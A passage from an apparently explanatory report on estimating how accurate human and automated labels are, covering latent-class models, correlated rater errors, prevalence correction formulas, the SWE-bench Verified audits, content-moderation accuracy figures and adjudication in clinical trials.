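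In the running example, both raters flag 32.38 answers and they split on 53.24. The same counts would arise if about 108 answers were harmful and each rater caught 55% of them with no false alarms, or if about 32 were harmful and each rater caught all of them but wrongly flagged 2.8% of the rest. An evaluator who has only these labels can't tell whether the true share of harmful answers is 3%, 5% or 11%.

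| Design, with yes-or-no labels | Free counts | Unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two raters, one set of items | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters, one set of items | 7 | 7 |
| Two raters, two sets of items (Hui and Walter) | 6 | 6 |
| Four raters, one set of items | 15 | 9 |

A third rater raises the free counts to seven and adds only two unknowns, so it can be possible to solve for all seven unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter found a method that needs only two raters but has them label two groups of items. Each group supplies three free counts, which makes six counts for six unknowns: the two raters' four error rates and one prevalence per group. The method assumes that the error rates are the same in both groups. The prevalences have to differ, because a second group with the same prevalence would add no new information. Hui and Walter's example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, both given to people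 in two populations.

An evaluator could try this with one set of answers to ordinary questions and another set of answers to prompts designed to provoke harm. However, it is doubtful that raters' error rates would be the same for both sets. Walter and Irwig describe work on schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, whose author expected a test to miss fewer cases where the disease was more common, because infections there would be heavier. Similarly, the harmful answers in the provoked set may be more blatant, so raters may miss fewer of them.

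### Shared errors defeat these methods too

All of these designs assume that raters make independent errors. If that assumption is wrong, having enough counts to solve for the unknowns doesn't make the estimates right. For example, if three raters all miss the same 20 disguised harmful answers, the Dawid–Skene model estimates a prevalence of 3.0% and a sensitivity of 80%, when the true values are 5% and 48%. The model can't distinguish those 20 answers from harmless ones because no rater flags them.

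Hui and Walter's design does no better. Suppose a second set of 1,000 answers contains 300 harmful ones, and 120 of these look harmless to everyone. Solving the six equations gives an estimated sensitivity of about 81% and estimated harmful shares of 2.9% in the first set and 17.4% in the second. The true shares are 5% and 30%.

Walter and Irwig expect real errors to be positively correlated, because clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. The clinicians then agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the estimated error rates are too low. Walter and Irwig report that Vacek found the same general tendency in Hui and Walter's design, although the estimated prevalence could be too high or too low. Shared errors can also raise the estimated error rates of someone who doesn't share them. The second X-ray reader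 had the highest estimated error rates, but Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors by the other two readers.

With four or more raters, the labels provide more counts than are needed to estimate the model, so evaluators can test whether the pattern of labels fits the assumption of independent errors. A poor fit warns that the errors may be dependent, though it may have other causes. A good fit is weaker evidence, since Walter and Irwig caution that the test may have little power to detect dependence. The test would be almost useless for detecting the blind spot in the running example, because an independent-error model with 30 harmful answers fits the labels nearly perfectly.

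A more elaborate model can partly allow for items that all raters find hard. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Meta used to measure the prevalence of rule-breaking content, where most items have three or fewer human labels. Software first scores each item by how likely it is to break the rules. The model then lets each rater's sensitivity and false-positive rate vary with that score, whereas CLARA, a related system, treats the score as another rater's label. The model can therefore account for raters all struggling with borderline posts, provided the score identifies those posts. But it still assumes that raters err independently on posts with the same score, so it can't detect a violation that both the software and the raters miss.

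Evidence from outside the group that shares the blind spot can reveal these errors. For example, evaluators could ask a toxicologist to recheck 100 randomly chosen answers from the roughly 934 that both raters passed. If both raters missed 20 harmful answers that the toxicologist would recognize, the sample will contain about two of them on average, with roughly a 90% chance of at least one. If the raters' errors were independent, the sample would contain 0.2 on average. In a clinical trial, researchers can use the later course of a patient's illness as outside evidence, for instance by counting deaths after heart failure events that a committee rejected.

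### Correcting a score for known error rates

If evaluators do know their raters' error rates, they can correct the overall score even without finding out which labels are wrong. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. It uses specificity, the share of truly negative items that a rater labels negative, which is one minus the false-positive rate:

corrected prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

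In the running example, each rater flags 5.9% of the answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected prevalence is (0.059 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.039 / 0.78 = 0.05, the true value. The numerator removes the flags that would occur if every answer were harmless, and the denominator scales up the rest to account for missed harmful answers. Evaluators can apply the same correction to automated graders' scores.

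When harmful answers are rare, a small error in specificity changes the corrected prevalence substantially. The corrected prevalence is 6.2% if the false-positive rate is really 1%, but 3.8% if the rate is 3%. An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity has a smaller effect, since the estimate is 5.7% if sensitivity is 70% and 4.4% if it is 90%. Walter and Irwig also conclude that specificity errors usually bias a prevalence estimate more than sensitivity errors do.

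Evaluators rarely know the error rates this precisely. Suppose they estimate the false-positive rate from 200 answers known to be harmless, and the rater flags 4 of them. The estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 5.0%. Over that range, the corrected prevalence falls from 6.4% to 1.2%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because dividing by 0.78 widens the margin around the observed 5.9% from about 1.5 percentage points either way to 1.9. Publishing only the corrected figure of 5% therefore makes the result look much more certain than it is.

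The formula can return a negative prevalence. If the rater flags 1.5% of a very safe model's answers and the evaluators believe that the false-positive rate is 2%, the corrected figure is −0.6%. The rater may by chance have produced fewer false positives than usual, or the assumed false-positive rate may be wrong for this model's answers.

A shared blind spot causes a larger error without any such visible sign. Each rater then flags 4.3% of answers. The formula would still give 5% with the raters' actual sensitivity of 48%, but it gives 2.9% with the assumed 80%. Evaluators could easily get 80% by measuring sensitivity against reference labels from people who had missed the same 20 answers, because the raters catch 24 of the 30 harmful answers that those people recognised.

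### Three developers per problem: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a programming test for language models. Each problem comes from a reported issue that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the old code and writes its own fix, which is then checked with automatic tests taken from the original fix and hidden from the model. If these tests require a detail that isn't in the report, correct solutions without that detail will fail.

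*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI had 93 developers screen the problems for such flaws. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand. Three developers then separately rated each of 1,699 problems from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the highest of the three ratings, so a 2 or 3 from a single developer was enough to remove a problem. It also removed problems with other major flaws.

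The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. OpenAI combined the labels cautiously, accepting that it would discard some sound problems. If each developer had independently caught 80% of flawed problems, fewer than 1% of the flawed problems would have got past all three.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) were confident that only 5% to 10% of the final problems were flawed. Their main reason was that three independent annotators had screened the problems, and the other was that the projects' maintainers had accepted the original fixes. They also inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and extrapolated from that sample.

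*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit by OpenAI, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. According to OpenAI's summary, at least 59.4% of the problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, though its detailed account also counts faults in the problem descriptions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one case, they imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had not asked for. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

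The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and models are more likely to fail a problem that has a broken test. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the flawed ones, about 82, would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Even this figure, the lowest consistent with the audit, is above Brand and Denain's range. The selection also made the audit poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions. Brand and Denain cite research in which some models' fixes passed the benchmark's tests but broke other parts of the software.

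Part of the gap may come from a change of standard, since the engineers in 2026 may have counted as serious what developers in 2024 rated as minor. Otherwise, either each developer missed many flaws or they tended to miss the same ones. The screening removed about 1,160 problems. If 16.4% of the roughly 539 that remained were flawed, the screening missed about 88 flawed problems, or at least 7% of all the flawed ones. If errors were independent, each developer would have had to miss at least 41% of the flawed problems for all three to miss 7%, because 0.41 cubed is about 0.07.

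Part of the explanation is probably that the three developers missed the same flaws. They all read the same description and tests, and any reader can easily overlook an unexplained function name. The 2026 audit started with information that the earlier screening lacked about which problems a capable model kept failing. Its best evidence also doesn't depend on six engineers agreeing, because anyone can run a correct fix with a different function name and see the test fail.

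OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and has since audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a procedure that checks models' attempts and failure records for signs that a problem is faulty.

### What the accountants checked at Meta

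Outside reviewers have twice examined Meta's figures on rule-breaking content without testing whether the labels behind them were right. An advisory group of experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance completed the first review in 2019. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) explains that the company did not set up the group to audit its labelling and that members had no access to user data. They judged the metrics reasonable based on what the company told and showed them. Plumb's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, a company summary of the findings, adds that the group thought Facebook's checks on content reviewers' accuracy were well designed, "if executed as described".

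The group's first recommendation was that Facebook publish accuracy rates. The company replied that reasonable people can disagree about whether ambiguous posts break the rules, so it is hard to define when a label is accurate. This is a real difficulty, but it applies equally to the prevalence figures, because Facebook can't estimate how many views go to violating posts without deciding which ambiguous posts count as violating.

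The accounting firm EY carried out the second review, with testing between October 2021 and March 2022, according to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023). In May 2022, EY reported that Meta had suitable internal controls and had fairly stated its metrics for the last quarter of 2021, in all material respects. EY expressly gave no opinion or other assurance on whether Meta had identified, labelled and acted on violating content in line with its own policies. Its conclusion therefore covers how Meta turned labels into published figures. EY could have reached the same conclusion even if every reviewer had mistaken a new slur for an innocent word.

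The rates Meta reports are so low that small labelling errors could account for much of them. If its final labels had wrongly marked 0.01% of harmless Facebook views as hate speech, those mistakes would have made up a third to a half of the 0.02–0.03% it published for that quarter.

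## Double labelling and the number of raters needed

Evaluators can use second labels either to correct individual labels or to estimate how many are wrong. If two people label every answer, evaluators can recheck each answer on which the two disagree. If the second person labels only a random sample, the disagreements help evaluators estimate how many labels are wrong in the full set, but the labels outside the sample stay uncorrected.

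In the running example, one rater mislabels 29 of the 1,000 answers, passing 10 harmful ones and flagging 19 harmless ones. A second rater who rereads 100 randomly chosen answers will see about three of these mistakes, but the two raters will disagree on about five of the 100 because the second rater makes mistakes too. Evaluators who assume the second rater is always right will put the error rate at 5.3% instead of 2.9%. An audit of 100 answers is also nearly useless for measuring sensitivity. It will include about five harmful answers, and if the first rater caught four of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 28% to 99%.

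When two people label every answer, the evaluators need a rule for settling conflicts. Often a third rater reads only the answers on which the first two disagree. This takes much less labelling than having three raters read everything and vote, and it gives the same final labels because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones.

| Rule | Readings | Harmful answers found, of 50 | False alarms | Share labelled harmful |
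| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rater | 1,000 | 40 | 19 | 5.9% |
| Two raters, harmful if either flags | 2,000 | 48 | 37.6 | 8.6% |
| Two raters, harmful if both flag | 2,000 | 32 | 0.4 | 3.2% |
| Two raters, a third on disagreements | 2,053 | 44.8 | 1.1 | 4.6% |
| Majority of five | Up to 5,000 | 47.1 | 0.1 | 4.7% |

A majority vote of three raters gets about 6 labels wrong, compared with 29 for one rater. The error in the overall score shrinks less, from 0.9 percentage points too high to 0.4 too low, because a single rater's misses and false alarms already partly cancel out.

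Majority voting helps only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If a type of harm is so subtle that each rater catches only 40% of cases, a majority vote of three raters catches 35%. Flagging an answer whenever either of two raters objects would catch 64%, but it would also raise many more false alarms. OpenAI accepted this trade-off when it screened the SWE-bench problems.

If the third rater labels only the answers on which the first two disagree, most answers will have two labels, but the Dawid–Skene method needs three. Evaluators would then have to estimate seven unknowns from five free counts. They can avoid this problem by also giving the third rater a random sample of the answers on which the first two agreed.

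### What a third rater adds

Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, worked out how labelling errors affect a comparison between two treatments. They assumed that the raters were blinded, so that errors were equally common in both groups. In that case, errors shrink a true difference by this factor:

1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

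The false-negative rate is the share of true events that raters miss, or one minus sensitivity. If the true difference is 20 percentage points and the false-negative and false-positive rates are both 5%, the trial will on average measure a difference of 18 points. If both rates are 15%, it will on average measure 14 points. When the treatments don't differ, these errors don't create a difference.

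Suppose evaluators compare the model in the running example with another whose answers are harmful 10% of the time. The true gap is 5 points. With one rater, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 0.02 − 0.20 = 0.78, or 3.9 points. With a majority vote of three raters, it is about 4.5 points.

The benefit of majority voting depends on whether raters make the same mistakes. Kahan and colleagues give the example of raters who each have a false-positive rate of 10%. If three of them err independently, the probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the majority's false-positive rate is 2.8%. If the three always make the same mistakes, it stays at 10%.

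They also simulated trials of 1,000 patients in which half the control group and 41.2% of the treated group had an event. With perfect labels, such a trial would detect the difference 80% of the time (80% power). The simulated raters mislabelled 20% of events and 20% of non-events, which cut the power of a trial with one rater to about 40%. Using three raters instead of one raised power from 40.1% to 55.9% when raters were weakly correlated (0.10), but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when the correlation was 0.90. Even with weak correlation, going from five raters to seven added only 3.7 percentage points.

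Kahan and colleagues conclude that trials will rarely gain much from more than three raters, because most reported correlations are above 0.50. They cite a range of 0.50 to 0.83 for experts reading colon videos in trials of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease.

This conclusion may understate what extra raters can do. The paper treats its correlation measure as equivalent to kappa, but in the simulation it appears to measure how far raters share mistakes. Kappa also rises when raters agree because they are both right. The two raters in the running example have a kappa of 0.52 even though their errors are independent, and the simulated raters with a correlation of 0.10 would have a kappa of about 0.42. A trial with a reported kappa of 0.50 may therefore be much closer to the case where a third rater helps than to the case where a third rater is a waste of money.

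Trial organisers also have to choose between hospital doctors and central experts, often without knowing which group makes fewer errors. Kahan and colleagues suggest combining one hospital doctor with two central experts as a hedge. This mixture did best in their simulation when the doctors missed fewer events and the experts raised fewer false alarms. When the doctors were better on both counts, one doctor alone was generally best, presumably because two weaker raters could outvote the better one. An evaluator who is unsure whether specialists or ordinary raters are better at labelling a certain type of answer could hedge in the same way by using both.

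### Rereading only the flagged answers

Trials often save central experts' time by sending them only the events that hospital doctors suspect. An event then counts only if both say it happened. The combined false-positive rate is very low because it is the product of their two rates, but an event that either misses is not counted.

If a second rater in the running example rereads only the 59 answers that the first one flagged, they will confirm about 32. The estimated harmful share is then 3.2%, while the true share is 5%. False alarms almost disappear, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 64%. The measured gap between the two models shrinks from 3.9 points with a single rater to 3.2.

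Kahan and colleagues point out a contradiction in this design. It relies on the hospital doctor to decide that an event did not happen, while treating the same doctor as too unreliable to decide that one did. They show that it introduces no more bias than having the expert judge every patient only if

expert's false-positive rate × (1 − doctor's false-positive rate) ≥ doctor's false-negative rate × (1 − expert's false-negative rate)

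The left side is the reduction in the false-positive rate, and the right side is the increase in the false-negative rate. For the invented raters, the left side is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and the right is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the condition fails by a wide margin.

Their remedy is to have the doctor pass on everything except definite non-events. Suppose the first rater does the same, and sends the second rater 98% of the harmful answers and 20% of the harmless ones. The second rater then reads 239 answers, finds 39 harmful ones and raises about 4 false alarms. If the second rater had read all 1,000 answers, they would have found 40 harmful ones and raised 19 false alarms. The remedy works only if the first rater can recognise clearly harmless answers.

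The argument against confirming only suspected events is mainly about bias, and is weaker for evaluators who just want to know which of two models is worse. About half the patients in the simulated trials had an event, but when events are rare, false alarms add a lot of noise, and removing them can make up for the events that the design loses. The next table shows how many answers per model the evaluators would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10% harmful answers, calculated with the standard large-sample formula.

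| Labelling | Average measured gap | Answers needed per model | Total readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect labels | 5.0 points | 432 | |
| One rater | 3.9 points | 743 | 1,486 |
| Second rater confirms flagged answers | 3.2 points | 703 | 1,516 |
| Two raters, a third on disagreements | 4.5 points | 495 | 2,040 |

Confirming flagged answers is about as efficient here as not checking them. Labelling more answers once each takes the fewest readings. Evaluators can often generate another 250 answers at little cost, whereas a trial can't easily recruit another 250 patients per group. To estimate what share of answers is harmful, evaluators still need better labels or a correction for known error rates. If the set of questions is fixed, more labels per answer may be their only option.

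Evaluators also use a confirm-only design when an automated grader reads every answer and people check only the ones it flags. If the grader has the same error rates as the hypothetical raters, even perfect checkers can confirm only the 40 harmful answers it caught, so the estimate can't exceed 4%. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified was similarly one-sided because it covered only problems that a model had often failed.

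Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company samples content that it has already acted on and estimates what share actually broke the rules. Violations that Meta left alone don't appear in that sample, but they can appear in the separate samples of what users see, which Meta uses to estimate prevalence.

Evaluators could do the same with one set of answers. Suppose a specialist who makes no mistakes rechecks the 59 flagged answers and a random 200 of the other 941, for a total of 259 readings. The specialist will confirm 40 of the flagged answers and find, on average, about two harmful answers among the 200, each of which represents 4.7 answers in the full set. The estimate will average 5%, but it will be imprecise. About one time in eleven, the sample will contain none of the 10 missed answers, and the estimate will be 4%.

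### Published error figures for moderators

Silver described weekly audits of Facebook's reviewers in 2018, but a widely repeated error figure comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, who wrote about moderators' mistakes in November 2018. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a New York University report by Barrett (2020), quotes him as saying that they "make the wrong call in more than one out of every 10 cases". Barrett multiplied 10% by the three million items that users and software reported each day to get 300,000 mistakes a day. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that people reviewed every item. The 10% also combines posts wrongly removed with posts wrongly left up, so neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate can be calculated from it. Audits also do not always settle who is right. Barrett found that moderators argued with quality-control reviewers,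 which took up time and soured the atmosphere at work.

Meta's newer figures look similar but measure the share of its removals that were correct, which Meta first reported for the third quarter of 2025. That share was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In the same report, Meta put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content posted. This percentage is much lower than the error rate among removals because it divides the same mistakes by all content posted, and Meta removed less than 1% of that content.

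These figures cover decisions by software as well as by people. Meta says a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025. The figures also depend on the people who label the audit sample. In the running example, 40 of one rater's 59 flags (68%) are correct, but a checker with the same error rates would confirm only 55% of them. Meta acknowledges that its labellers' mistakes could affect the measurement but says they typically don't.

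When Meta compares people with software, it gives relative figures. Meta claims in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Without the reviewers' error rate, readers can't tell whether the rate fell from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports an accuracy of 99.2% for its moderation systems in the European Union in the first half of 2025. According to Tech Policy Press, TikTok has defined its error rate as the share of videos and ads that it reinstates after an appeal, and counts everything else as accurate. The figure therefore doesn't show that TikTok makes far fewer errors than Meta. If a company wrongly removes 10 of every 100 posts it takes down, but only 8% of the people affected appeal successfully, it will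 reinstate 0.8% of the posts it removed and can report 99.2% accuracy.

Because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case, figures based only on appeals err in the opposite direction and are not error rates for moderation in general. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Courthouse News reports that an EU appeals body overturned 70% of more than 1,400 refusals to take down reported hate speech.

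Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, shows how little we can learn from counting appeals. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals hardly changed, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more innocent posts, but we can't tell how many, because willingness to appeal varies between people and groups. Davy notes that the DSA requires indicators of accuracy only for automated moderation. This helps explain why companies publish so little about the accuracy of their human reviewers.

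### Asking for another label only when it is needed

Collecting a fixed number of labels per item wastes effort on easy items. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA, a Facebook system that requests another review of an item only if confidence in its label is too low. CLARA works much like Dawid and Skene's method, but also uses scores from software that estimate how likely each post is to break the rules. In production, it saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting.

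The confidence threshold matters a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose evaluators in the running example stop collecting labels for an answer once either label is at least 90% likely to be right. A single "harmless" label already makes an answer 98.9% likely to be harmless, because so few answers are harmful. About 941 answers will therefore get no second reading, including the 10 harmful ones that the first rater missed. On average, the procedure will find 38 of the 50 harmful answers, with fewer than one false alarm, after 1,086 readings. A majority of three would find about 45, but needs nearly twice as many readings.

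This is a milder form of the problem with rereading only flagged answers. The software scores partly protect CLARA from it, because a high score can lower confidence in a reviewer's "harmless" label and trigger another review. Evaluators without such scores could reread a random sample of the answers that one rater passed.

Facebook could also estimate the prevalence of violations without simply counting the final labels. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues reported in *CLARA* (2020) that the system's estimate was unbiased in their experiments and remained reliable when reviewer quality changed.

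### Raters who are not independent

Three raters are worth much less than three if they tend to make the same mistakes. For numerical scores, a standard formula gives the number of independent raters that would produce an equally precise average:

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, three raters are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than two.

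Some of this correlation comes from the items, because people's mistakes often depend on how difficult the task is, as Nguyen and colleagues observe. If 20 of the 50 harmful answers look harmless to everyone, a majority vote of three raters finds 27, only three more than a single rater, and a hundred similar raters could find at most 30.

Shared training can have the same effect. Training makes labels more consistent, but it also passes on the trainer's mistakes. If the trainer teaches that any dose within the limit on the packet is harmless, every rater will accept the paracetamol answer from the opening example. Adding more graduates of the same course won't help, but adding a rater from another background probably will.

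Raters may also see one another's labels. In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) consider review systems at technology companies in which a later reviewer can see an earlier reviewer's decision. They propose an experiment in which one group of reviewers sees earlier decisions and another doesn't. Where an auditor can't interfere with the process, they suggest comparing changes over time between a group whose procedure changed and one whose procedure didn't. They don't report a measured effect.

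Copying between raters would be worth measuring because it can raise kappa while making the final labels worse. Suppose the second rater in the running example copies the first rater's label on half of the answers, and an independent third rater still settles disagreements. Agreement between the first two rises from 94.7% to 97.3%, and kappa from 0.52 to 0.76, but the final labels identify 42 harmful answers instead of 45 and contain 10 false alarms instead of 1.

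Using the same language model creates a similar dependence between raters who have never met. Suppose three raters work separately, but each asks the same model about some of the answers and uses its label. If the model has the same error rates as the raters, each rater's accuracy does not change.

| How the three raters work | Harmful answers the majority finds | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
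| Each judges every answer alone | 44.8 | 1.1 |
| Each adopts the model's label on a random 40% of answers | 43.1 | 7.4 |
| Each adopts the model's label on every answer | 40 | 19 |

At 40%, kappa between two of the raters rises from 0.52 to 0.60, so the labels again look more reliable. If every rater always follows the model, the evaluators pay three people but get only one opinion. The loss would probably be greater if the raters consulted the model that wrote the answers, because a model that recommends a dangerous dose may well judge the same dose to be safe.

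This problem can be hard to notice when the language model is more accurate than the raters, because consulting it improves each person's labels even though the second and third opinions add less. Evaluators can check for the dependence by having several popular language models label the same answers and then having specialists recheck a sample. If raters repeat one model's mistakes much more often than they make other mistakes of similar difficulty, they have probably been consulting it.

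## How disagreements are adjudicated

When two raters label an answer differently, adjudication determines which label is used in the results. Some adjudicators also overrule undisputed labels, as endpoint committees in clinical trials do when they reject a hospital's diagnosis.

### Votes, rulings, meetings and committees

The simplest procedure is to have a third rater label the disputed answer, ideally without seeing the first two labels, and accept the majority label. With two possible labels, three votes always produce a majority, but with more labels all three raters may differ. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* (Farrant, Easton et al., 2019) describes a rule for such cases in POINT, a trial of 4,881 patients who had had a minor stroke or a brief stroke-like episode. Two randomly selected experts classified each reported event separately, and a third did the same if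 they disagreed. If the third agreed with neither, the adjudication committee's chair decided.

A senior rater with more expertise or authority, such as a chair, can settle a disagreement alone. This is quick and keeps the standard consistent, but nobody checks the senior rater's decisions.

In a consensus meeting, the raters discuss the case until they agree on a label. Unlike a vote, a meeting lets one rater point out a sentence that the other overlooked. But one rater may give way because the other is more confident.

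A standing committee works under a charter that sets out who belongs to it, what evidence they see and how they break ties. Because organisers write the charter before the cases arrive, they can't pick a procedure after seeing which one gives the result they hoped for. The committees in the Novartis heart failure trials combined two separate verdicts, a discussion and a ruling by the chair, in that order.

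When only disagreements are adjudicated, errors that the raters share go uncorrected. In the running example, an adjudicator who settled all 53 or so disagreements correctly would raise the number of harmful answers found to 48 of 50, compared with 44.8 if a third ordinary rater settled them. If 20 of the harmful answers look harmless to every ordinary rater, the total would be only about 29, even with the perfect adjudicator.

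### Discussion or separate votes

Kahan and colleagues compared experts who vote separately with experts who discuss each case before voting. Discussion can lower the experts' error rates if they share what they know. It can also make their errors more alike, especially if one member dominates. Three experts then give little more than one opinion, and if the dominant member is a poor judge, the results may be worse than with separate votes.

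Kahan and colleagues simulated three experts who each mislabelled 20% of events and 20% of non-events, with a correlation of 0.50. Discussion could change the error rates by up to two percentage points in either direction and raise the correlation by up to 0.4. It helped when it lowered the error rates, although a very large rise in correlation could cancel out a small improvement. Separate votes were better when discussion raised the correlation without improving accuracy. Kahan and colleagues chose these changes themselves, so the simulation can't show how discussion affects experts in real meetings. For trials in ulcerative colitis, they recommend separate votes, since meetings cost much more and may not improve accuracy.

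Suppose two raters label all 1,000 answers separately, then meet to discuss the 53 they disagree on. If the first rater dominates the discussion and the second always gives way, the final labels are the same as the first rater's original labels, with 40 harmful answers found and 19 false alarms, even though the evaluators paid for a second reading and a meeting.

A meeting would have to settle more than 49 of the 53 disputes correctly to do better than a third vote here. The threshold is this high partly because the invented raters make purely random mistakes, which a fresh reader can easily catch. Real disputes are more likely to involve difficult answers, on which a third rater would also struggle and a discussion might help more.

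Evaluators can check whether one rater dominates by recording who changes their mind. If one rater wins 45 of 53 disputes, that person may be right more often, or the other may be deferring. A specialist could find out which by rereading some of the disputed answers.

In *RubRIX*, Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an automated grader for advice that language models give to people caring for relatives with dementia. Three of the researchers each checked the grader's judgements on 50 different responses, then went through all 150 together in a meeting. They endorsed the grader's judgement in 137 cases when working alone and in 133 after the meeting, so the discussion changed at least four verdicts. The figures don't show whether the discussion made the verdicts more accurate. Because only one person checked each response in the first round, the figures also don't show how often the researchers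 would have disagreed.

### Whether adjudication changes the results of trials

Many trials have recorded both the site doctors' labels and the committee's, so researchers can analyse the same trial with each set. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) did this for 47 trials, with 275,078 patients in total, whose outcomes required some judgement. For each trial, the reviewers used each set of labels to calculate an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event under two treatments. They then divided the site doctors' odds ratio by the committee's. A result below 1 means that the site doctors' labels made the new treatment look better than the committee's did.

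The average was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), so on average the committees made no difference to the estimated effect of treatment. The reviewers also grouped the trials by whether the site doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving and by how events reached the committee.

| Site doctors | How events reached the committee | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
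| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blinded | Any route | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Not blinded | Site doctors identified them | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| Not blinded | Someone identified them independently of the site doctors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |

The three groups differed by more than chance would easily explain (P = 0.03). One plausible reason is that a committee can't fully undo the bias of unblinded doctors if it sees only the events those doctors chose to report. But all three intervals include 1, and the most striking figure comes from only two trials. The subgroup results are a reason to study how cases reach a committee, which Cochrane calls for, but they don't establish how much this matters.

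The POINT trial, which compared clopidogrel plus aspirin with aspirin alone, fits the overall pattern. Its site doctors were blinded. Adjudication reduced the count of major ischaemic events, mostly strokes, from 320 to 298. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, was 0.76 with the site doctors' labels and 0.75 with the committee's. Farrant and colleagues found that doctors and adjudicators agreed on 91% of these events, but on only 58% of deaths from ischaemic vascular causes. The organisers had added that category to the protocol but not to the reporting form, so the doctors couldn't select it.

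The evidence from other stroke trials is similar. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reviewed 12 studies and found no trial whose result would have changed without adjudication. They had written half of the studies, and they lacked enough data from another 74 trials that might have qualified for their main analysis. In nine trials, adjudication cost an average of about £2,300 for each decision it changed.

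The same review describes simulations based on five stroke trials, in which mislabelling between 1.9% and 6% of patients in a way that favoured one treatment was enough to change the result. Random errors had to be far more common to have that effect. In one simulated trial with 5,000 patients, doctors had to mislabel about 65% of events before the trial missed a real effect. Adjudication is therefore most likely to be worth the money when the people who supply the first labels know which treatment they are judging.

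### What the heart failure committees rejected

The table uses Wandel and colleagues' patient counts from the seven Novartis trials to look more closely at the events that committees reject. The first two columns give the share of patients hospitalized with heart failure, according to the site doctors and then the committee. The other columns give the share who later died.

| Trial | In hospital: site doctors | In hospital: committee | Died after a confirmed event | Died after a rejected event | Died, no event reported |
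| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PARADIGM-HF | 18.9% | 13.0% | 36.7% | 36.4% | 14.2% |
| ATMOSPHERE | 25.3% | 16.0% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 20.4% |
| PARAGON-HF | 22.1% | 15.3% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 10.7% |
| ASTRONAUT | 30.9% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| RELAX-AHF-2 | 18.1% | 16.2% | 18.6% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| ALTITUDE | 7.9% | 4.9% | 33.2% | 34.2% | 9.5% |
| NAVIGATOR | 2.4% | 1.7% | 37.0% | 35.6% | 6.0% |

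(Wandel and colleagues count patients who died on the day they entered hospital as having no event.)

In most of the trials, patients whose events the committee rejected died about as often as those whose events it confirmed, and much more often than patients with no reported event. ASTRONAUT is the main exception, but only 95 of its patients had a rejected event, and 18 of them died. The committees may have rejected many real cases of heart failure. But Wandel and colleagues point out that, in these trials, a hospital stay for any reason is associated with a higher risk of death. The deaths therefore don't prove that the site doctors had the diagnosis right.

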